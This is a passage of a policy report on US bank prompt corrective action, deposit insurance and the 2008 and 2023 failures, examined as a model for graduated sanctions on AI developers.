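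Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will carry out the plan. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized for four consecutive quarters. Without it, a parent company could let the bank fail and lose only its investment. The law limits the parent's liability to the smaller of 5 percent of the bank's assets when it became undercapitalized and the bank's capital shortfall when it fails to comply with the plan. The first limit is $49 million here. If the bank breaches the plan when its ratio is 2.6 percent, the shortfall is about $14.4 million, so the parent owes no more than that.

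The bank also cannot let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next unless the agency has accepted the plan, the growth is consistent with it, and the bank's capital ratio is rising fast enough. This makes it harder for the bank to gamble with more insured deposits. The bank needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or start a new line of business. Its application must describe its progress on the plan and explain how the expansion would help, according to the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019), a manual for staff who handle such applications.

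If the bank misses the deadline, submits an unacceptable plan or fails to carry out its plan in any important respect, the agency must treat it as significantly undercapitalized and apply the next set of restrictions. The same happens if the parent refuses to give the guarantee.

At 2.6 percent, the bank is significantly undercapitalized because of its ratio alone. It can no longer pay senior executives a bonus or raise their pay above their previous average without written approval. If it has not submitted an acceptable plan, the agency may not approve either. The agency must also take at least one action from a list in section 38. Normally it has to take three of them:

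- require the bank to sell enough shares to become adequately capitalized, or to merge if there are already grounds for a takeover by the authorities
- restrict its dealings with affiliated companies
- limit the interest it pays on deposits to local market rates

The agency can omit any of the three if it finds that the action would not serve the purpose of section 38. Raising capital would take about $14.4 million from investors, some of which might only cover losses not yet in the accounts.

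The agency can also order the bank to shrink, abandon a risky activity, sell a subsidiary or elect a new board. It can dismiss directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalized. The 180-day condition protects managers who arrived recently to repair the damage. A dismissed executive can appeal, but must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank. The FDIC's enforcement manual, *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), notes that officials can dismiss someone who did the bank no harm to bring in a better-qualified replacement.

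After the last loss, the bank's ratio is 1.8 percent, which makes it critically undercapitalized. It needs the FDIC's permission for any major transaction outside its usual business, for certain high-risk loans and for any material change in its accounting methods. The accounting restriction makes it harder for managers to improve the bank's apparent condition. After 60 days, the bank must normally stop paying interest and principal on subordinated debt, which ranks below its other debts.

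Within 90 days, the supervising agency must appoint a receiver, who sells or winds up the bank. With the FDIC's agreement, it can instead appoint a conservator to run the bank, or take another action if it explains in writing why that would work better. The FDIC's example is a rescue by new investors that is waiting for regulatory approval. Any decision to take other action expires after 90 days unless the agency makes a new one.

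The agency must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is substantially following its plan, is profitable or has a sustainable upward trend in earnings, and is reducing the share of its loans that are bad. The heads of the supervising agency and the FDIC must also both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. Even without this exception, the bank could stay open for about a year after becoming critically undercapitalized.

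The bank still has $17 million of capital on paper, so closing it should cost the insurer nothing if the receiver can sell the assets for close to their stated value. A discount of 1.8 percent would wipe out that capital, and a discount of 10 percent would leave the fund and the bank's uninsured creditors about $79 million short. Such discounts do occur. When Republic First Bank of Philadelphia failed in April 2024, the FDIC estimated its loss at $684 million, or about 12 percent of the assets in the bank's last financial report.

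### What the agency must do and what it may do

The word "mandatory" describes only part of section 38. The table separates the duties from the choices.

| Category | What the law requires | What the agency may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalized | No dividend or management fee that would leave the bank undercapitalized | Whether to impose tighter treatment for unsafe conduct |
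| Undercapitalized | Close monitoring, a restoration plan with a parent guarantee, limits on growth and expansion | Whether to use the actions on the list for significantly undercapitalized banks |
| Significantly undercapitalized | The restrictions above, limits on executive pay, and at least one action from the list | Which actions to take, and whether to omit the three that normally apply |
| Critically undercapitalized | The restrictions above, FDIC limits on activities, a stop to most subordinated debt payments, and a receiver or documented alternative within 90 days | Whether to seek the FDIC's agreement to an alternative and whether to renew it |

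The restrictions on dividends, growth and executive pay take effect as soon as the bank has notice of its category. No official has to decide to impose them, so q, the chance that a detected breach leads to the penalty, should be close to 1. Orders to raise capital or replace managers require a decision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency normally gives the bank at least 14 days to respond before issuing such an order. In an emergency it can issue the order immediately, and the order normally remains in force while the bank appeals. If the bank disobeys, the agency can go to federal court or impose fines.

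Regulators have the most discretion over timing when they close a bank, but section 38 makes delay harder to justify. Before 1992, the bank stayed open if officials did nothing. To delay closure now, the agency must put its reasons in writing, persuade the FDIC and repeat the process every 90 days. The FDIC's role matters because the FDIC, unlike the OCC and the Federal Reserve, pays for the failure. When the FDIC itself supervises a state bank, no second agency has to agree.

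The FDIC can also appoint itself receiver if necessary to reduce the risk to the fund, though its 2022 manual calls this a seldom-used remedy. These rules do not prevent losses from being recognized late. If a bank overvalues its loans and examiners do not challenge the valuation, its reported capital stays high and the restrictions do not take effect.

### Unsafe banks that still have enough capital

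GAO warned in 1991 that capital usually falls after a bank's other problems have begun. It recommended measuring unsafe conduct and tying specific regulatory responses to the results. Congress included a limited version in section 38(g), which lets an agency treat a bank more strictly than its capital would require.

The agency can do this if the bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition, or if it has received a less-than-satisfactory rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity and has not corrected the problem. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay withdrawals and other bills as they fall due.

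An agency can reclassify a well-capitalized bank as adequately capitalized. This matters because only well-capitalized banks can freely take brokered deposits, which middlemen place on behalf of savers. But the restriction is easy to lift. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the FDIC granted 53 waivers for brokered deposits from 2023 to 2025 and denied none.

Under section 38(g), the agency can impose restrictions meant for undercapitalized banks on an adequately capitalized bank, though it cannot demand a capital restoration plan on that basis alone. It can also treat an undercapitalized bank as significantly undercapitalized. It cannot reclassify a significantly undercapitalized bank as critically undercapitalized, so its use of section 38(g) does not start the 90-day deadline for closure.

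Officials must decide each use of section 38(g). The bank has at least 14 days to respond in most cases and can ask for a hearing, which the FDIC normally holds within 30 days. The final decision can take up to 60 more days. If the well-capitalized bank in the example had reckless managers, the agency would have to prove its case and could then move the bank down only one category. If the bank's capital fell below 4 percent instead, the restrictions would begin without an argument about its managers, and this difference made capital the dominant trigger.

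### Reviews after a large loss

Section 38 also puts supervisors under scrutiny. When a failed bank causes a material loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, the supervising agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of the agency's management, must investigate and report within six months of the loss becoming apparent. The report must explain why the loss occurred, assess how the agency supervised the bank and applied section 38, and recommend improvements. The agency must release the report to anyone who requests it, with only limited deletions.

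A loss is material if it exceeds $50 million. The threshold can rise to $75 million for a year if inspectors general expect so many failures that the reviews would overwhelm them. Two banks failed in 2024. Republic First's loss was far above the threshold. First National Bank of Lindsay, in Oklahoma, had an estimated loss of $42 million, which was below the threshold but equal to 39 percent of the bank's assets. For smaller losses, the inspector general only has to determine whether unusual circumstances justify a full review.

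In reviewing Republic First, the inspector general found that FDIC examiners had identified the bank's risks but had not taken the supervisory action that good practice called for. The bank held bonds that had lost value, but accounting rules allowed it to leave much of that loss out of its capital ratios. When it could no longer hold the bonds to maturity, it had to recognize the losses, and all its capital ratios immediately fell below zero. The inspector general reported a similar failure to act on known risks at First Republic, a much larger bank that failed in 2023.

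These reviews make forbearance riskier for the officials responsible, but they happen only after the fund has lost money. A supervisor who delays faces no review if the bank happens to recover.

### Deposit insurance premiums

When a bank's capital falls, its deposit insurance can become more expensive under a system separate from PCA. PCA itself does not fine the bank for the decline. The FDIC recounts that every bank paid an early premium of about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits. In 1993 the FDIC began charging according to risk, with rates from 23 to 31 cents.

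Established community banks currently pay initial deposit insurance rates of 5 to 32 cents per $100, according to the Kansas City Fed. The FDIC now applies the rate to roughly a bank's assets minus its equity, rather than to its deposits. Small banks' rates depend on financial ratios and supervisory ratings, as S&P Global explains, while large banks' rates depend on a more complex scorecard that also accounts for how much their failure could cost. Supervisory ratings cover management as well as capital, so a badly run bank may pay more before its capital falls. Premiums reflect risk, so a bank can pay a high one without having broken any rule.

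At the start of the example, the bank would pay about $470,000 a year in premiums at the lowest rate and $3.0 million at the highest. The difference of about $2.6 million gives a healthy bank some reason to be careful. But the nearly insolvent thrift described earlier, which is about the same size, could increase its owners' expected stake by $34 million by making a single bad gamble. No premium in the current range would remove that temptation, so PCA also has to restrict what weak banks do.

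A bank's premium depends on the condition of the insurance fund as well as the bank's own risk. After the banks' fund reached its target in 1995, the FDIC cut rates sharply, and from 1996 the safest banks paid nothing. From 1997 to 2006, the average annual rate never exceeded a quarter of a cent per $100. In 2009, after a wave of failures, it reached 23 cents. A bank's premium could therefore rise sharply from one year to another without the bank becoming riskier.

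The FDIC (2022) raised initial rates by 2 cents from January 2023. In June 2026, with the fund above its legal minimum, it proposed reversing that increase for small banks and cutting large banks' rates by 1 cent. Orrick InfoBytes (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the proposal would also raise the threshold for a large bank from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. A large bank could earn another half-cent reduction by preparing a data room that would help the FDIC sell the bank if it failed. That discount would reward a specific precaution, so it is closer than a capital-based rate to how a premium for AI developers might work.

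### Ending deposit insurance

The FDIC can terminate a bank's insurance under section 8(a) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act for unsafe or unsound practices, an unsafe condition or violations of law. This power is separate from prompt corrective action, and the FDIC is not required to use it at any capital ratio.

Congress protected existing depositors when a bank loses its deposit insurance. Their insured deposits, minus any withdrawals, remain covered for between six months and two years, as the FDIC decides. The bank keeps paying premiums during that period, but new deposits are uninsured. Existing depositors therefore have time to move their money, although a bank that cannot offer insurance on new deposits may not survive for long.

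A rule that took effect on November 2, 2026, narrowed the grounds for termination. Courts had often relied on a 1966 definition, under which an imprudent practice was unsafe if its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The new rule focuses on practices likely to materially harm a bank's finances or create a material risk of loss to the fund. The OCC and the FDIC explain in the Federal Register (2026) that they want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Critics of the proposal objected that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of trouble. The agencies replied that their experience did not support this, and that examiners could still act on such weaknesses if they were serious enough.

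The FDIC almost never has to apply the definition when it terminates a bank's insurance. All 58 terminations from 2022 through 2025 were voluntary, and 53 involved banks that no longer had any deposits.

| FDIC enforcement actions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary termination of insurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cease-and-desist actions | 19 | 28 | 33 | 22 | 102 |
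| Removal or prohibition of directors and officers | 28 | 43 | 41 | 36 | 148 |
| Civil money penalty actions | 27 | 28 | 35 | 21 | 111 |

The threat of termination could still be real despite the zeros, since some banks may correct their behavior to avoid it and a failing bank usually goes into receivership first. But the FDIC used lesser sanctions hundreds of times in the same four years, including fines and orders against individual managers, so a bank deciding whether to break a rule has recent reason to expect those penalties instead.

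## The bank failures of 2007 to 2010

Few banks were failing during the first 15 years of prompt corrective action, but 325 banks and thrifts failed between 2007 and 2010. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General, puts the cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund at $82.4 billion. Losses were this high even though supervisors mostly applied the restrictions as Congress had written them.

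### The quiet years

The early record of prompt corrective action looked good. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) counted 1,235 institutions in the undercapitalized or lower categories in 1992 and only 14 in 2005. Over the same period, the share of institutions that were well capitalized rose from 94 percent to just over 99 percent, and most of them held more capital than that category required.

These trends could reflect banks' efforts to stay clear of the law's restrictions, but they could also reflect a long boom, and the numbers alone aren't enough to separate the two effects. Profits add to capital, and the industry earned more than $133 billion in 2005. The count also starts at the end of the previous banking crisis, when many banks were unusually weak.

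GAO also checked how supervisors had handled 24 of the 157 institutions that fell below a PCA capital threshold between 2001 and 2005. In six cases supervisors had decided that PCA was not warranted, for example because the bank had misreported its capital. Of the other 18 institutions, 15 stayed open, merged or closed at no cost to the fund, and three failed and cost the fund money. GAO did not choose the sample at random, so these results don't show how often PCA worked overall. Weak banks could also find buyers or new investors more easily in those years than in 2009.

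No insured bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, and the Comptroller of the Currency later partly credited PCA for this. But in 2007 GAO repeated its warning that capital tends to fall late in a bank's decline. All 18 banks had appeared on a supervisor's watch list before or when their capital category dropped.

### What happened to 569 banks

In 2006 and 2007, fewer than five banks a quarter became undercapitalized for the first time. From 2008, the average was 48 a quarter. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked all 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

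| Position at the end of September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Open, but still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open, adequately capitalized and off the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the fund money. Only about 5 percent of the banks had clearly recovered, although the outcome for the 223 in the second row was not yet known. The inspectors general studied an overlapping group of 489 banks that were undercapitalized at some point between January 2006 and March 2010. By the end of 2010, 291 of those had failed.

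Congress had expected a troubled bank to pass through the categories one at a time, giving each set of restrictions a chance to work, but many banks deteriorated too quickly. GAO found that 69 of the 270 failed banks entered PCA as significantly undercapitalized and 39 as critically undercapitalized, so 40 percent skipped the first stage. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Submitting a capital restoration plan and getting it approved can take 105 days, more than half of a two-quarter period.

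Another 25 banks failed without entering PCA. GAO's analysis suggests that they may have had more capital than the others but fewer assets they could sell quickly, or that they relied more on deposits from large investors, who could withdraw at short notice. One was Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings and loan association. Its failure cost the fund nothing because the FDIC arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase.

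GAO left out 13 institutions that stayed open with special government assistance, some of which officials granted because they feared for the whole banking system. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive help or extra time. If so, the banks whose failure would have done the most damage were the least likely to face the prescribed penalty for a breach.

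### Losses with and without PCA

To see whether PCA had saved the fund money, GAO compared the failed banks that had gone through it with those that had not.

| | 270 banks that failed after PCA | 25 banks that failed without PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss to the fund, as a share of assets | 27.7% | 29.1% |
| Mean loss, as a share of assets | 28.0% | 25.6% |
| Smallest and largest loss | 1% and 87% | 0% and 61% |
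| Average loss in dollars | $246 million | $443 million |
| Median assets | $263 million | $372 million |

The median loss to the fund was slightly lower for banks that had gone through PCA than for those that had not, but the mean loss was slightly higher. GAO then ran a regression that held constant the banks' securities, bad loans and deposits. Losses on banks that had gone through PCA were lower by 1 to 3 percentage points of assets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even for the largest estimate, a gap at least that big would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if PCA made no difference.

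A gap of 1 to 3 percentage points would still matter if it were real. The 270 banks that failed after undergoing PCA had average assets of about $956 million, so the gap would be worth roughly $10 million to $29 million per bank, or $2.6 billion to $7.7 billion in total. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, GAO could easily have missed an effect of this size. The result is therefore weak evidence either way on whether PCA reduced the cost of a failure.

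A more basic limit is that the comparison includes only banks that failed. Suppose that without PCA, 60 banks of equal size would fail, each costing the fund 28 percent of the bank's assets. With PCA, 20 raise capital in time and survive, while the other 40 fail at the same 28 percent. The fund's losses drop by a third, but the loss per failed bank is unchanged, so GAO would find no effect using its method. If the 20 survivors were the healthiest of the 60, the average loss among the failures could even rise, and PCA would appear harmful.

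The 25 banks that failed without going through PCA don't show what would have happened without the law either. They had operated under the same thresholds as everyone else and may have held extra capital because of them. Neither column of the table captures any deterrent effect on banks that never came near failure. That effect is the more important one for graduated sanctions, since their main purpose is to prevent breaches.

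### Closed on time, at a large loss

PCA worked better against forbearance. In the 1980s officials had often left critically undercapitalized institutions open. Under PCA, the inspectors general found, supervisors closed 105 of 117 such institutions within the 90-day limit and the other 12 within 129 days, as the law's extensions allowed. Supervisors told them that the deadline helped because state officials and bankers could easily understand it.

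Banks that failed in this crisis also had more capital on paper than those that failed between 1980 and 1994. One quarter before failure, the median bank had equity of 1.76 percent of its assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent in the earlier period. Supervisors had largely met Congress's standard of closing banks before their capital ran out.

The banks' reported capital did not exist. For 190 failed banks, the inspectors general compared the book value of the assets with what the FDIC's advisers thought they would fetch in an immediate sale. The median discount was 36 percent. A bank with $100 million of assets on its books and $1.76 million of capital would owe about $98 million. At the median discount, its assets would raise $64 million, leaving a shortfall of $34 million. The FDIC usually did better by selling a failed bank to a healthy one and agreeing to share later losses, but no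 capital threshold close to the existing ones could have covered such a gap.

The loss rate on failed commercial banks was higher after PCA than before it, at 25.1 percent for 2006 to 2010 compared with 11.4 percent for 1980 to 1994. For thrifts, excluding Washington Mutual, it barely changed, from 25.4 to 24.9 percent. FDIC officials cautioned that the recent figures were estimates that might change over the next five to ten years, as the loss-sharing agreements ran their course. The decline in the earlier crisis was also long and gradual, whereas in 2008 the value of construction loans and other property lending collapsed within months. The higher loss rate therefore doesn't prove that PCA made matters worse, but it does show that prompt closure didn't bring losses close to zero, as many economists in 1991 had hoped it would.

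Banks are supposed to set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, which lowers their reported capital, but many delayed until examiners insisted. Between 2008 and November 2010, 43 percent of the FDIC-supervised banks with the second-worst overall rating had to make material corrections to their financial reports, as did half of those with the worst rating. The corrections generally reduced reported capital. In July 2010, the Comptroller of the Currency observed that 45 national banks had failed since January 2008, and that nearly all of them had been comfortably above the well-capitalized level a year before failing.

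This was a less visible kind of forbearance. Officials must explain in writing why they let a critically undercapitalized bank stay open past the deadline. But if they accept an optimistic valuation of a property loan, which is an ordinary judgment, the bank never reaches that category and the deadline never applies. Sanctions on AI developers could have the same problem if they depended on the developers' reports on their own safety tests.

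Deposit insurance premiums did little to make up for the weak trigger. The ten most expensive failures cost the fund $36.1 billion, about 44 percent of its total losses. The FDIC charged those ten banks $385 million in premiums for 2004 through 2011 and collected $243.5 million, or 0.67 percent of what the fund lost on them. Insurance spreads losses across all members, so the failed banks' own premiums would not be expected to cover those losses, but charges this small gave the banks' owners little reason to avoid the lending that ruined the banks.

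### Two years of warnings

Supervisors knew that most of these banks were in trouble. GAO reviewed 252 failures and found that 82.5 percent of the banks had been on a watch list during their last two years. For those banks, the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. GAO does not report how many surviving banks were on the same lists, so the figure does not show how often supervisors raised false alarms.

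Enforcement was less reliable. GAO used the reviews that inspectors general write after costly failures to look for the first action, other than PCA, that supervisors took against each of 136 failed banks. Among the 60 that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28 percent had faced no such action until their last 90 days, and half had faced none until their last 180 days. Supervisors acted sooner against the banks that failed later, and the shares fell to about 8 and 22 percent.

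The inspectors general reconstructed the sequence in more detail for 120 failed banks. Examiners rate a bank from 1, the best, to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating on the same scale. An overall 4 or 5 puts it on the problem list. An informal action is a voluntary promise by the bank's board, while courts can enforce a formal one. The table gives the median number of days between each event and the bank's failure.

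| Supervisor | Examiners identified the problem | Informal action | Overall rating of 4 or 5 | Formal action | Bank became undercapitalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | 886 | 402 | 269 | 104 | 115 |
| Federal Reserve | 1,211 | 992 | 340 | 280 | 106 |
| OCC | 1,060 | 264 | 261 | 232 | 82 |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | 2,159 | 308 | 274 | 244 | 100 |

Each number is a separate median, so the gaps between columns are approximate. Even so, at every agency more than two years passed between the first sign of the fatal problem and the first order a court could enforce. At the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the crisis, the gap was about five years. PCA's restrictions began roughly three to four months before failure.

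The FDIC was typically the last supervisor to take formal action, at about the time the bank became undercapitalized, even though it pays when a bank fails and so should have had the strongest motive to act early. A financial stake was evidently not enough to make a supervisor act quickly.

Hindsight makes these delays look worse than they may have seemed at the time. The inspectors general started from banks that had failed and worked backward to the first warning. Of 1,122 problem banks in their study period, 679 never became undercapitalized, and only 25 of those failed. Some of the rest may have recovered because supervisors intervened, and others might have been fine anyway.

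Examiners often said that when a bank had healthy earnings and capital, they found it hard to persuade its managers, or their own superiors, that its lending was dangerous. The FDIC had drawn the same lesson from the 1980s. Congress had tried to address the problem in 1991 through section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which required regulators to set standards for matters other than capital, including numerical standards for asset quality and earnings. In 1994, after concerns about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the numerical requirement and let regulators issue guidelines instead of rules. Supervisors other than the OCC then rarely used section 39, and the OCC required compliance plans from only 21 institutions between January 2006 and March 2010. The OCC was also the only agency to move a bank into a lower capital category for unsafe conduct, which it did twice.

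Better triggers than capital were available. At the end of 2007, nonperforming loans, mainly those on which borrowers had fallen behind, equaled 3.2 percent of assets at the banks that later failed and 1.0 percent at similar healthy banks. The banks that later failed still had a leverage ratio of 9.5 percent, almost twice what a bank needs to count as well capitalized. GAO built a statistical model from capital, earnings, bad loans, liquid assets and reliance on unstable funding. Using data from early 2008, GAO estimated that the banks that would fail without ever entering PCA had an average 20 percent chance of failing within about a year, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. GAO fitted the model to the same crisis it was explaining, which makes the results look better, but it had taken the indicators from research on earlier failures.

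### The regulators' defense

Bank regulators told GAO that PCA was never meant to rescue banks in a collapse as steep as that of 2008. They saw it as a safeguard for cases where other enforcement had stalled, for instance because a bank was contesting an order. They also credited it with several benefits that a comparison of loss rates would not show.

State officials often have the legal power to close a state bank, but they can come under heavy pressure to leave it open. The regulators said that PCA gave them authority to resist and a procedure to follow, which was useful because few of them had closed a bank since the early 1990s. The 90-day deadline also gave the FDIC and possible buyers advance notice of a failure. Buyers had time to inspect the bank's loans, and FDIC officials said that buyers bid more as a result. The officials also said that banks often held more capital than the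 thresholds required, to avoid triggering the restrictions.

The evidence for these benefits is mostly testimony from the people who run the system, though the record of closures supports the first benefit and the high capital levels of 2005 are consistent with the last. GAO also surveyed 29 people, of whom 15 were regulators and the rest were researchers and bankers. Of the 28 who answered the question about incentives, 27 agreed that PCA encourages banks to avoid or correct a shortage of capital. Only 16 thought PCA helped to reduce forbearance, and nine did not. Two of the 29 thought abolishing PCA would help to limit losses, while 23 wanted to change it.

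In its written reply, the FDIC objected that nobody could say how large the losses from the worst financial crisis since the Depression would have been without PCA. It added that GAO had stopped counting before the crisis was over, and that the FDIC expected most of the 888 banks then on its problem list to survive. The Federal Reserve blamed the low recovery rate on the difficulty of raising capital in those years. GAO answered that PCA matters most in periods of distress.

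That is a fair answer, but the Federal Reserve's point also suggests that a sanction requiring a firm to raise money will work worst when many firms are in trouble together. A capital restoration plan often depends on new investors, and an order to sell shares always does, but investors have little to spare in a crisis. They may be even less willing to invest if they expect the supervisor to close the bank and wipe out their investment, a drawback that some of those GAO interviewed raised. A limit on dividends or growth does not require the firm to find an investor.

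The Federal Reserve largely agreed with GAO's main criticism. It wrote that the capital triggers usually take effect only after a bank's weaknesses have eroded its capital, so PCA does not prevent losses to the fund. It denied that its own enforcement had been inconsistent but accepted that early warnings "did not always result in appropriate and timely supervisory actions."

GAO recommended that regulators consider raising the capital thresholds, varying them with a bank's risks, and adding triggers tied to unsafe practices. The FDIC was wary of triggers based on management, liquidity or concentrated lending, which it thought were more likely than capital triggers to have unintended consequences. It argued that capital measures apply to every bank and that everyone knows the thresholds in advance.

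In 2013, the regulators raised the minimum for risk-weighted Tier 1 capital by 2 percentage points for both well-capitalized and adequately capitalized banks, but left their leverage thresholds unchanged. The regulators also set up a working group to consider triggers other than capital. As of June 2015, the group was still weighing the pros and cons, according to GAO, and the regulators had not added any.

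## Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Silicon Valley Bank: triggers that came too late

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were in the highest category of their own version of prompt corrective action when the US government took control of them in September 2008. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders and either keep them or package them into securities that they guarantee against borrowers' defaults. They dominated US housing finance, so closing them as the FDIC closes a small bank could have halted much of the country's mortgage lending. Silicon Valley Bank's capital also looked strong when the bank failed in March 2023.

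### Capital rules for two dominant companies

Under a 1992 law, which Congress amended in July 2008, the companies' regulator sorts them into four categories: adequately capitalized, undercapitalized, significantly undercapitalized and critically undercapitalized. A company must pass two tests to be adequately capitalized. The minimum test requires core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, equal to at least 2.5 percent of the company's assets plus 0.45 percent of its off-balance-sheet obligations, such as guaranteed securities. A loss of 45 cents on every $100 of guaranteed mortgages would use up all the capital required for them. The risk-based test requires enough capital to survive a simulated shock to interest rates and credit, plus another 30 percent of that amount.

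The U.S. Code's *12 USC 4616* prescribes much the same sanctions for a significantly undercapitalized company as a bank would face. The regulator must take at least one action from a list, but has no deadline for doing so. A critically undercapitalized company generally goes into conservatorship, in which the regulator runs it. None of these sanctions applies to an adequately capitalized company.

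The regulator had already tried a sanction for problems other than low capital. It required Freddie Mac from January 2004, and Fannie Mae from September 2005, to hold 30 percent more capital than the statutory minimum because of weak accounting and internal controls. In November 2007, Freddie Mac missed the higher requirement by about $1.9 billion. Four months later, the regulator cut the surcharge to 20 percent for both companies, citing their progress on controls and their promises to raise capital. It cut Fannie Mae's to 15 percent in May 2008.

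The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which replaced the previous regulator that summer, published the companies' capital as of June 30, 2008.

| Billions of dollars | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | 32.6 | 28.7 |
| Minimum plus the regulator's surcharge | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| Core capital held | 47.0 | 37.1 |
| Risk-based requirement | 36.3 | 20.1 |
| Total capital held | 55.6 | 42.9 |

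Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed every test. If the regulator had kept the surcharge at 30 percent, Freddie Mac would have needed $37.3 billion of core capital and fallen about $200 million short. It would still have been classified as adequately capitalized, because its category depended on the statutory minimum. But the surcharge was the only requirement Freddie Mac was close to missing, and the regulator had relaxed it.

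### Adequately capitalized until the takeover

On June 9, 2008, OFHEO, the regulator that FHFA later replaced, classified Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as adequately capitalized as of the end of March (OFHEO 2008). Its director, James B. Lockhart, repeated that assessment on July 10 and said that their capital was well above the requirement (Lockhart 2008). On August 22, Christopher Dickerson, the deputy director who oversaw supervision of the two companies, told Freddie Mac that it would probably keep the same classification for the second quarter (Dickerson 2008). Fifteen days later, he recommended that the government take Freddie Mac over.

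Dickerson (2008), in *Proposed Appointment of the Federal Housing Finance Agency as Conservator*, called Freddie Mac's reported capital "distorted and unrealistic". About half of it, $18.4 billion, was deferred tax assets. These are mostly future tax savings, which a company can use only if it earns taxable profits. Dickerson expected no profits for at least 18 months. Bank regulators capped deferred tax assets at 10 percent of capital. Under that limit, Freddie Mac would have had about $20.5 billion in capital, below its $28.7 billion minimum.

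Even the bank rule would not have classified Freddie Mac as critically undercapitalized, because the critical level under that rule was at most about $16 billion. But Dickerson also wrote that the company's core capital was negative once he removed all intangible items. Freddie Mac could therefore be in the top category or the bottom one, depending on which assets counted.

The supervisors knew about many of Freddie Mac's other problems. In a 2003 consent order, its board had agreed to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, but it had still not done so. Examiners criticized its management of credit risk in 2005, 2006 and 2007 as it bought riskier mortgages. After the surcharge cut in March 2008, the board agreed to raise at least $5.5 billion, but it had not raised the money by September, and by then private investors were unwilling to provide it. The regulator had cut the surcharge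 without waiting for Freddie Mac to raise the money, and had no automatic penalty for its failure to do so.

FHFA could lower a company's classification because of unsafe conditions, but it did so only after the takeover, when it reclassified both companies as undercapitalized as of June 30. A public downgrade during the summer might have frightened the investors whose short-term loans kept the companies running. Freddie Mac's managers had avoided selling assets to raise cash because they feared it would signal weakness to the market. Supervisors have a strong reason to delay a downgrade that could start a panic.

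### Control passed to the state, but the companies kept operating

FHFA placed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship on September 7. Its legal grounds for the Freddie Mac conservatorship were unsafe practices, an unsafe condition, the loss of assets and earnings, and doubts about whether the company could pay its debts. It did not need to show that capital had fallen below a threshold.

As conservator, FHFA took over the powers of the boards and shareholders while the companies kept buying and guaranteeing mortgages. The Treasury offered the companies secured loans and agreed to buy preferred stock as needed to keep their net worth positive. FHFA then suspended the capital classifications and the binding requirements, since the Treasury's money had made them largely irrelevant. The companies were still in conservatorship more than 15 years later.

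Conservatorship was easier to impose than closure because the state could take control from owners and managers without cutting off lenders and homebuyers. The threat of a change of control might likewise be more credible for a dominant AI developer than the threat of exclusion. But FHFA acted only when Freddie Mac could no longer raise private capital, so the penalty, though severe, came too late to stop the company from buying the risky mortgages. Conservatorship also left the government responsible for the companies' debts, with no easy way to return the companies to private control.

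### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. From 2019 to 2021, its assets grew by 198 percent and those of Signature Bank in New York by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the two banks' combined uninsured deposits at $231.1 billion in 2022, nearly 90 percent of their total deposits. Uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

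SVB had invested much of that money in long-term securities, which lost market value when interest rates rose. The losses stayed out of the capital ratios until the bank had to sell them, as happened at Republic First a year later. At the end of 2022, SVB's parent company had a common equity Tier 1 ratio of 12 percent and Signature had one of 10 percent, both above the 6.5 percent that a bank needs to count as well capitalized. California closed SVB on March 10, 2023, and New York closed Signature two days later.

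Supervisors had been warning both banks since 2018. The table shows GAO's count of the new matters requiring attention that the Federal Reserve sent to SVB each year, including the more urgent matters requiring immediate attention.

| Year | New findings | Findings about liquidity or risk management |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 2 |
| 2019 | 14 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9 | 0 |
| 2021 | 19 | 6 |
| 2022 | 15 | 4 |
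| 2023, to March | 1 | 0 |

In 2021, examiners told SVB that its internal tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals had "foundational shortcomings". The tests relied on comparisons with banks unlike SVB. SVB also failed some of its own tests and had no workable plan for raising cash in an emergency. The Fed downgraded the bank in the summer of 2022 and began an informal enforcement action that July, but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

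Signature's record was similar. The FDIC told it in 2018 to improve its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan, and those recommendations were still unresolved in 2023. The FDIC lowered the bank's liquidity rating in the 2019 examination cycle but took its first enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

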